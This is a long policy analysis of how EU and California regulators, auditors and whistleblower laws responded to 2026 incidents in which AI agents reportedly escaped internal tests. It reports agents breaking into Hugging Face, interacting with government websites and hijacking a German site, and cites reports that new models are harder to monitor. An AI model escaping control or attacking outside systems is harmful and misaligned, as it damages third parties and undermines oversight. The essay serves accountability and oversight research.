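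The UK's AI Security Institute has hired faster than the EU's AI Office. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, roughly 90 of them technical, less than two years after its launch. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's budget, and it can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved there in 2025. The institute is Europe's best-staffed public team for testing AI models, but it is not a regulator and cannot fine a developer for refusing to cooperate, because the UK has no law like the AI Act. The AI Office can impose such fines but has had trouble hiring people to do the tests.

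### Recruiting from the companies being regulated

A regulator that hires a former employee of an AI developer gains someone who knows where such companies keep their test records and which excuses are plausible. Hiring her also risks capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the industry it oversees. She may still own shares in her old company or have friends there, or she may believe a certain shortcut is harmless after years of hearing so from colleagues.

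Officials who hope to join a developer later are another source of bias, and the AI Office's short contracts make this worse. New contract staff start on one-year contracts and can stay for at most six years. When they leave, specialists in testing the most capable AI models have fewer employers to choose from than lawyers do, and several of the best-paid jobs will be at companies they used to supervise. The Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to these posts, but such rules cannot easily stop officials from thinking about their next job.

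A regulator that refuses to hire from industry can still be influenced by it. If nobody at the office understands a developer's tests, officials have to accept the company's explanation of them, which could give the company more influence than one sympathetic employee would. Ambition can also make an official stricter, because finding a flaw that the company's own engineers missed can impress a future employer.

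Ambition is less likely to help when the office decides on penalties. An official can show a future employer her skill by finding a flaw, but she gains little by demanding that it pay a billion-euro fine. The office could therefore let people with industry ties examine models but leave decisions about fines to career officials. It could also keep recruits off cases about their former employers for a few years. These precautions require more staff. If only two people in the safety unit can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one of them used to work for its developer, barring her from the case leaves only one person who can assess the model.

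## What regulators did after the 2026 incidents, and why

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By 4 December, the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies. But it had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic, or announced a formal investigation of either company over their agents' break-ins. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November.

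| Date in 2026 | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | Bonta announces a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack | The attack, which Hugging Face and then OpenAI had made public |
| 24 August | The Commission sends its first formal requests for information | For the questions about training data, missing documents. For the safety questions, the cause is unclear |
| 29 September | Bonta serves a subpoena on OpenAI | The attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's models |
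| October | The Commission formally questions OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents | The companies' own reports, which the AI Office found insufficient |
| November | The Commission asks both companies for more details | The same incidents, and reports that new models are harder to monitor |
| November | Bonta sues OpenAI | His investigation |
| 24 November | The Commission receives the companies' replies | Its own requests |

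### Europe's requests for information

Before August, the AI Office relied on informal talks with developers, and the European Commission said this would not change when its powers took effect. The Commission also learned of the summer's incidents informally. Its officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before they became public, Reuters reported (Foo, 2026). For OpenAI, this presumably means before its role became public, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

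The Commission probably sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. The later date may have come from a LinkedIn post by Commissioner Virkkunen, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

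The requests were also binding, despite their title, "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies can ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model. Requests about the models themselves fall under a different article of the AI Act, which requires that the developer "shall supply the information requested" (European Commission, *Article 91*). A developer that ignores such a request risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its safety duties.

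Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. This was proactive enforcement of a duty that an official can easily check by looking at a company's website.

The other set concerned safety and went to developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists some of the subjects, such as how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give external evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations. The incidents may have prompted these questions, but the AI Office could have planned to ask them anyway. A spokesman for the Commission told AFP that it took the incidents very seriously, but gave no details of its discussions with the companies.

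The October requests were clearly about the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 9 October, the office's scientific panel held a special meeting about models that escape their developers' control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

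In November, the Commission followed up with its questions about the number and location of incidents. According to Uuk, it also asked what the companies had changed in response, and about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The French technology site KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests, presumably those of October and November, and that the replies came on 24 November.

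### What a formal investigation would add

Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

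Opening proceedings would give the European Commission few new ways to gather evidence. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can already demand documents and test models. In an urgent case, it can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. Proceedings are the formal route to a fine. The Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and it could still close the case without a penalty.

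The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a normal limit of ten. A delay from December to January therefore has little effect on the Commission's ability to impose a fine. It could matter more for safety, because a developer that releases a model about every four months will keep doing so while the Commission decides.

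### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but Attorney General Bonta investigated it anyway. He announced the investigation in August and served the subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

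CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI. The week before, the company had disclosed that its own review found its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and looked forward to giving Attorney General Bonta information.

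Bonta sued OpenAI in November under laws much older than SB 53, seeking civil penalties and an injunction. OpenAI had not been fined in the case by early December.

The Federal Trade Commission is conducting its own investigation. Attorneys general from both parties, including Bonta, wrote to Congress asking it to regulate large AI developers. Some members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, but Mission Local reports that they had little success.

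### Finding out who complies with SB 53

At a state hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. A lack of incident reports cannot show whether companies are complying.

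The state would need different evidence to check each duty. To learn whether a developer follows its safety framework, an auditor would have to compare the developer's promises with its test logs, though a sample might be enough. Suppose the auditor picks 20 evaluations at random and finds no violations. If 14% of the developer's evaluations had broken the framework, the auditor would have had only about a 5% chance of finding none, so the true share is probably lower. If the auditor checked 60 evaluations and found no violations, the same reasoning suggests that fewer than about 5% of the developer's evaluations broke the framework.

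This works only if the auditor can choose from a complete list of evaluations, because a developer that picks the 20 itself can leave out the bad ones. For incidents, the auditor would have to search the developer's logs for escapes and compare the results with the reports the state received. Bonta might obtain some of this evidence from OpenAI through his subpoena, but it would not cover Google or Meta.

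### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The AI Act exempts some research and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models in an internal test when they escaped. According to Constantin, lawyers say the exemption means the Act does not cover such testing. An exemption like this makes sense because a developer has to set its models dangerous tasks to learn what they can do, and it might run fewer tests if each one could lead to a fine.

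The main counterargument rests on Article 55. KultureGeek points out that its duty to assess and reduce risks extends to the development of models. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, OpenAI would have breached the article by failing to assess properly whether its agents might escape, and the attack would be evidence of that failure.

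The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty applies before release. This makes it harder to argue that the whole Act applies only from release. But notifying the Commission about a model is a much lighter duty than testing it safely, and legislators could have wanted to require only notification before release.

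The dispute is about how the exemption fits with Article 55. If the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, the Article's reference to development has little effect, but if Article 55 always takes precedence, the exemption does little for developers of the riskiest models. A court might take a middle position, such as applying Article 55 to a company that already sells such a model in the EU and is testing a successor. Article 55 would then apply to OpenAI but not to a start-up with no product.

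If the lawyers are right, a developer could use a dangerous model in its own tests for a year, and the Commission could not penalise it for careless testing during that time. The developer might also delay a release to stay outside the Act. If the Commission is right, it can act before customers get the model, but it will need officials who can judge whether a sandbox was secure.

The Commission can ask questions without settling this. Article 91 lets it request any information it needs to assess a developer's compliance, and a company's failure to contain one model is relevant to whether it properly assesses the risks of the models it sells. A developer could refuse to discuss a test it considered exempt, but OpenAI and Anthropic both replied.

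### Why regulators went no further

Five explanations could account for these events, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | Regulators send questions quickly but slow down when they have to analyse evidence |
| No complainants | Regulators respond to victims and news stories but miss breaches that nobody reports |
| Laws that did not cover the event | Regulators take no action or turn to other laws |
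| Political restraint | Regulators go easy on American companies, or wait until the political risk falls |
| New powers | Regulators begin with mild steps, while those with older powers move faster |

Gaps in the law best explain what happened in California. The Office of Emergency Services said the attack fell below the threshold, which more inspectors would not have changed. It did not say it was too busy to examine the attack. Bonta then relied on older laws, as we would expect if the problem was a gap in the law.

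State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Wiener is running for Congress, so he has an interest in saying this. But SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which could have given the state another way to learn about OpenAI's testing. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. CBS News reports that Newsom has since signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards.

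In the EU, the best explanation is that the powers were new. The AI Office moved from informal talks to general questions in August and specific ones in October, and Bloomberg expected a formal investigation four or five months after the powers took effect. Regulators with older powers moved faster. Bonta made a public attack in July and filed a lawsuit in November. In January 2026, the Commission itself opened a formal investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, an older EU law on online platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission acted after manipulated sexual images made with X's chatbot Grok appeared on the platform.

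Neither comparison is exact, though. Bonta has far more lawyers than the AI Office, and anyone could see the images on X and identify some of the victims. The Hugging Face attack also took place before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Their safety duties had applied since August 2025, but OpenAI could argue that it cannot be fined for something it did before the penalties took effect. The Commission might answer that the company's failure to assess risks properly continued after that date.

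The evidence that political pressure restrained regulators is mixed. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google in July, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In the US, he signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. Regulators therefore had reasons to hesitate, but the Commission had announced the Google fine knowing that Trump objected to such fines, and Bonta sued OpenAI despite the executive order.

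Pressure could still affect the timing of a case. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one easier to reach. About a month after the elections, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations. That timing would be consistent with the Commission having waited for the political risk to fall, but the report also came ten days after OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's questions, which is a simpler explanation. A long delay after officials finish assessing those replies would be better evidence that pressure was holding the Commission back.

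Staff shortages explain less of this record than the earlier comparison of salaries and headcounts might suggest. The AI Office was able to question more than 30 companies three weeks after it gained its powers because sending similar questions to many companies takes little work. Ten officials could read the answers in 15 working days if 30 companies each sent 500 pages and each official read 100 pages a day. Checking the answers against test logs would take much longer and require technical specialists. The clearest sign of a shortage would be the Commission accepting companies' answers without checking them.

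Nobody had fined OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack even though the victim had announced the break-in, so a lack of complainants cannot be the reason. It may still explain why all the public cases involve agents that did something to an outsider and none involves a skipped evaluation.

In the EU, even victims may have no channel for reporting the model behind an attack. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its new public Complaint Tool covers AI systems, while its channels for reporting the underlying models are for people who work with developers and for companies that build on the models. A company whose network an agent has attacked may belong to neither group.

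### The breaches nobody publicised

The Hugging Face attack drew the attention of the Commission, Bonta and the Federal Trade Commission. That doesn't show that AI developers are closely supervised, because regulators act only on the breaches they hear about, and those may be quite different from the rest.

Suppose developers commit 100 breaches in a year and five become public. If three regulators act on each of the five, newspapers will report 15 enforcement actions, but the other 95 breaches will have had no response. A fourth regulator that follows the same news stories would raise the number of actions to 20 without finding another breach.

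The breaches that become public are also not a random sample, because outsiders can discover an attack on another organisation much more easily than a shortened test. For example, Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. The response to the Hugging Face attack is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after a shortened test.

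Regulators that follow the news can also put the most pressure on the companies that disclose the most. The October and November questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both told the Commission about incidents. A developer that monitored its agents badly and found nothing may have received only the general questions in August.

Disclosure does not fully explain the Commission's choice of companies. Meta also publicised incidents in which its agents acted without authorisation, and it is supposed to face closer scrutiny because it has not signed the Code of Practice. Yet Bloomberg's report of planned investigations names only OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's incidents may have been less serious, or the Commission may have questioned Meta privately.

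Before the powers took effect, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The Commission's August safety questions partly followed this approach, since they went to developers of the most advanced models and covered subjects such as external evaluation. The Commission could go further by asking all of these developers, including those that have disclosed no incidents, how many they have had.

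## Getting more from few inspectors

A regulator looking for unreported breaches can send its few inspectors to the companies most likely to be breaking the rules, or publicise what they find so that other companies take notice. It can also leave some of the checking to outside auditors. Economists have tested each of these approaches in factories and other workplaces.

### What one more inspection achieves

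Inspected workplaces often have more accidents than others because inspectors go where accidents happen. A simple comparison could therefore make inspections look useless or even harmful. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided most of this problem by studying firms in high-injury industries that California inspectors had picked at random. It compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones, using records from 1996 to 2006. According to *OSHA Inspections* (Blanding, 2012), injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no loss of sales or jobs.

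The comparison group did not come from the same draw, though. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the same title, the researchers did not know which other firms inspectors could have picked, so they had to find comparable ones themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip selected firms, and skipped firms may have ended up in the comparison group. The department's reviewers rated the evidence moderate.

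A larger study of federal inspections had a proper control group. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, describes 13,251 workplaces that entered an OSHA lottery between 2001 and 2010. They typically had two to four times the national injury rate. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, and those that inspectors visited had 4% fewer. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard.

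Each visit cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate of 2.4 fewer injuries (9%) over five years. It seems to cover the same programme over a longer period. The lower estimate also does not adjust for later inspections at 24% of the workplaces not selected in the draw, which would have made the two groups more alike.

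Extra inspections had much less effect in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. These plants complied only slightly more often.

### Choosing where to inspect

The Gujarat regulator already targeted its inspections. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most could receive ten. Many of the experiment's random inspections therefore went to plants that the regulator had chosen to inspect rarely. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

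The California study instead compared inspected firms with firms that had gone at least two years without an inspection, all in dangerous industries. The two results are compatible, because an inspector's first visit in years to a dangerous workplace can easily achieve more than another visit to a plant that the regulator already considers fairly clean. Money may also explain some of the difference, since an employer that prevents injuries pays less in compensation, while a factory that cleans its wastewater mostly benefits the people downstream.

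Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting those workplaces. The simpler rule of inspecting workplaces where the most injuries were likely would have worked nearly as well.

But that rule works only if firms report injuries honestly. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate alone leads OSHA to many firms that comply fully. Such targeting also misses firms that under-report their injuries and firms where a serious hazard has not yet hurt anyone.

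An AI regulator that inspected the developers with the most reported incidents could make the same mistake, since developers that monitor carefully report more incidents. Inspectors can also use past violations to choose targets, as in Harrington's model, but a regulator that has never inspected a developer has no record of violations.

A regulator with only a handful of developers to oversee can visit them all, but it still has to decide what to examine at each one. Suppose a team can check 20 evaluations a year at a developer. It might choose 15 that look risky, such as those with scores just below a danger threshold, and pick the other five at random. If the random checks found as many faults as the targeted ones over several years, the team would know it was looking for the wrong signs.

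California does not routinely inspect its frontier developers, so the first inspections might achieve a lot, as they did at the state's dangerous workplaces. But the employers in that study seem to have saved money by becoming safer. A developer that has to run a longer safety test may lose a week of sales, so it has more reason to resist an inspector's recommendations.

### Publicity as a sanction

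In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases nationwide about workplaces whose penalties passed a fixed cutoff, either $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. It sent them to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. Workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff are probably much like those just below it, but only the first group got press releases, so later differences between the groups were probably due to the publicity.

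After a press release about one workplace's penalty, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The effect was weaker further away. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%, so reading about a neighbour's penalty seems to have improved an employer's compliance more than an inspection would have.

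Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. He told Safety+Health (*‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020) that this figure relied on some assumptions, and mentioned about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles. If each of those workplaces improved about two-thirds as much as it would after its own inspection, the combined effect would equal that of about 210 inspections.

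The figure cannot apply to frontier AI because there are too few developers. If a regulator named one of six developers and the other five all improved as much as they would after an inspection, the press release would have the same effect as five inspections. It would still be well worth issuing, and the other five would certainly hear about it.

Johnson's main result also concerns neighbouring workplaces. An early draft of the study (Johnson 2014) examined the workplaces that OSHA had publicly named. They seemed to comply better afterwards, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant, partly because the sample was small. The evidence that publicity deters other companies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reforms the company named.

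Employers seem to have responded to bad publicity mainly because they feared how their own workers would react. The American Economic Association reports that workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong, probably because the publicity helped workers to make demands. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they have leverage because a rival would gladly hire them. Publicity might work on a developer whose staff care about safety and would leave over a skipped test, though it would have less effect if they already knew about the skipped test and had stayed.

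Shaming a company may also be less effective when it is already in the news. A press release about a small factory may be the first thing its neighbours read about it. OpenAI's customers had read about its agents' break-ins for months before California sued, so another story would probably change few minds.

A regulator could still tell people something new. For example, an official finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework would be harder to dismiss than the Midas Project's accusations. The press also pays more attention to break-ins than to shortened tests. Publicity could therefore be most useful for breaches that the press wouldn't cover without a regulator's announcement.

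OSHA's press releases reported violations that its own inspectors had found, so they did not discourage employers from reporting problems themselves. An AI regulator could likewise name companies only for breaches it discovered itself, or for incidents the companies had tried to hide. A fixed cutoff like OSHA's would also help protect officials from accusations of shaming only the companies they dislike.

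### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Outside auditors can do far more checking than a small regulator, but the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. An auditor who reports a fault may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract others. Auditors of hiring software in New York City have this conflict of interest because they have to find their own clients.

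Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a way to reduce the conflict. Gujarat's High Court had created an audit system for heavily polluting plants in 1996, and auditors measured each plant's pollution three times a year. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

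Yet plants, auditors and officials all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and made these changes for the rest:

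- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

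Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low reading. The new system reduced false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from how the system treated auditors, not simply from hiring more honest ones.

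Plants with the new audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, although a few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity or water, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits made plants clean up if they then faced a serious penalty, but plants slightly over the limit rarely did.

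The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the parts support each other. A lottery does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the work, and back-checks are weaker if a lenient auditor can still expect plants to rehire him. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

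The results cover only two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### Who audits AI developers

The audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53 would have started in 2030 and checked each year whether a developer followed its own safety rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the late start would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Developers would presumably have hired and paid the auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system.

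The July 2025 version of the bill would also have made developers disclose whether their outside evaluators were independent, and what limits developers had put on the evaluators' work and on what the evaluators could reveal. The final law requires developers to disclose only how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can therefore report that it used an evaluator without revealing that it could veto the evaluator's findings.

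Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can keep out unskilled auditors, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Gujarat's regulator certified every auditor in the experiment, and those under the old system still filed false reports. If developers in Illinois choose and pay their own auditors, annual audits there will have the same weakness.

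Six AI companies also promised in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Anthropic went further in October and gave METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

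The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat. SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, on dates fixed in advance | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat's experiment | A lottery | A central fund | The same | The plant and the regulator |
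| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Not specified in detail | A committee of the company's board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled system for such work | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | The public, apart from some redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled system for such work | Material for a narrow review | The public, if Anthropic approves |

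None of the AI arrangements includes a lottery, a central fund or back-checks. The accord is the weakest because the auditor reports to the company's board. Independent board members may want to know about a danger that managers have hidden, and they are supposed to make sure the company fixes it. But if they do nothing, the regulator and the public may never hear about it.

METR is in a much stronger position. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have office space, computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers, which should discourage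 Anthropic from removing a passage just because it is embarrassing.

Redactions can still matter, because facts about how a company builds a model may be both trade secrets and evidence of danger. The same report says that Anthropic and OpenAI both at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement for its own evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

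Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners who work permanently inside large banks. METR's evaluators have similar access, but a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change, which METR has no authority to do at Anthropic. METR may also worry that a harsh report would end its access to Anthropic or discourage other developers from inviting it in. But it also has a reputation to protect, because developers gain little public trust from an evaluator that nobody believes.

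In Gujarat, the researchers thought concern for reputation might encourage honest audits when there were few auditors. They doubted this was enough, because recent American history suggested that a few firms could still produce unreliable reports when nobody supervised them.

Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture raises more doubts about independence. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for outside evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on any one developer, but the specialists who do the evaluations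 might depend on one.

### Adapting the Gujarat reforms to AI

AI evaluators assigned by lottery would need longer terms than the auditors in Gujarat. An evaluator may take months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, and an annual draw would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it is expensive to learn a client's business. For each developer, a regulator could take a list of qualified organisations, remove those with ties to that developer, and draw one of the rest for a three-year term. If the list were short, the draw would matter less than preventing the developer from choosing or dismissing its evaluator.

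The industry could easily afford a central fund. Anthropic plans to invest at least $200 million a year. A twentieth of that would pay 20 evaluators $500,000 each, and a levy could spread the cost across all developers. The regulator would have to set the fees and handle the payments, because an evaluator that billed the developer directly would still have an incentive to please it.

Back-checks of models could be easier in one respect than back-checks of factories in Gujarat, because a developer can store a copy of the exact model it tested and a second team can test that copy weeks later. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker may get different readings.

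But two teams may also get different scores because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, but AI testers often don't. A regulator should treat a large gap between two scores as a reason to ask how each team ran the test. If it automatically cut an evaluator's pay over a gap, evaluators might copy whatever method they expected the back-checkers to use, even if they knew a better one.

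Back-checks would save officials a lot of time. In the earlier example, ten specialists could check all 18 models that six developers release in a year. If outside evaluators did those checks and officials repeated a fifth of the work, the regulator would need only two specialists. The outside evaluators would still need ten, but they could pay more than a public agency can and hire people of any nationality.

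Penalties would still matter even if audits were honest. Under SB 53, an auditor might report that a developer had skipped a $20 million test, but the Attorney General could seek only $1 million for the violation. The developer would be in much the same position as a Gujarat plant that was honestly audited, found slightly over the pollution limit, and kept polluting.

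## Whistleblowers, private lawsuits and watchdog groups

An audit covers only a sample of a developer's work, so even an honest auditor may miss a skipped test. The engineers who normally run the test would know at once. An engineer who reports it makes the complaint that members of the public might make if they knew. Private citizens with a right to sue and watchdog groups that study what developers publish can also act on the public's behalf. These outsiders usually know much less than an employee, but the employee risks far more by acting.

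### Who exposes corporate fraud

People endangered by corporate fraud, like those endangered by a skipped safety test, often don't know about it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) identifies who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, as many as auditors (10%) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%) combined. Employees have an advantage because they come across evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it.

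In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the company allegedly fired the whistleblower, forced her to quit or significantly changed her job.

Cash rewards seem to make employees more willing to take this risk. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are more often available in health care, because the government pays for a lot of it. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the sample but only 14% of those in other industries, and the gap remained after adjusting for other differences between industries. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. An earlier draft of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found that the rewards affected detection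 without increasing frivolous suits.

These figures cover only exposed frauds, so they cannot show how many stayed hidden. They also come from a comparison of industries, not from an experiment. Still, the study found a clear difference where rewards were available, but no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. The sample ended only two years after that law passed, which may have been too soon to detect an effect.

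SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them, and a reward based on its fines would be small. A whistleblower who received 15% to 30% of a $1 million penalty would get $150,000 to $300,000, or about two to four months' pay for an engineer earning $1 million a year. By comparison, 15% of the $1.2 billion maximum EU fine in the earlier example would be $180 million.

AI employees can also lose shares in their company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

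### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, as enacted, gives the widest protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangers that involve no violation of the law.

| Who reports | What they can report | To whom |
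|---|---|---|
| Covered employees | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| Other employees | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
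| Contractors and outside evaluators | Nothing under these protections | Nobody under these protections |

Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right. Neither list of recipients includes journalists or watchdog groups.

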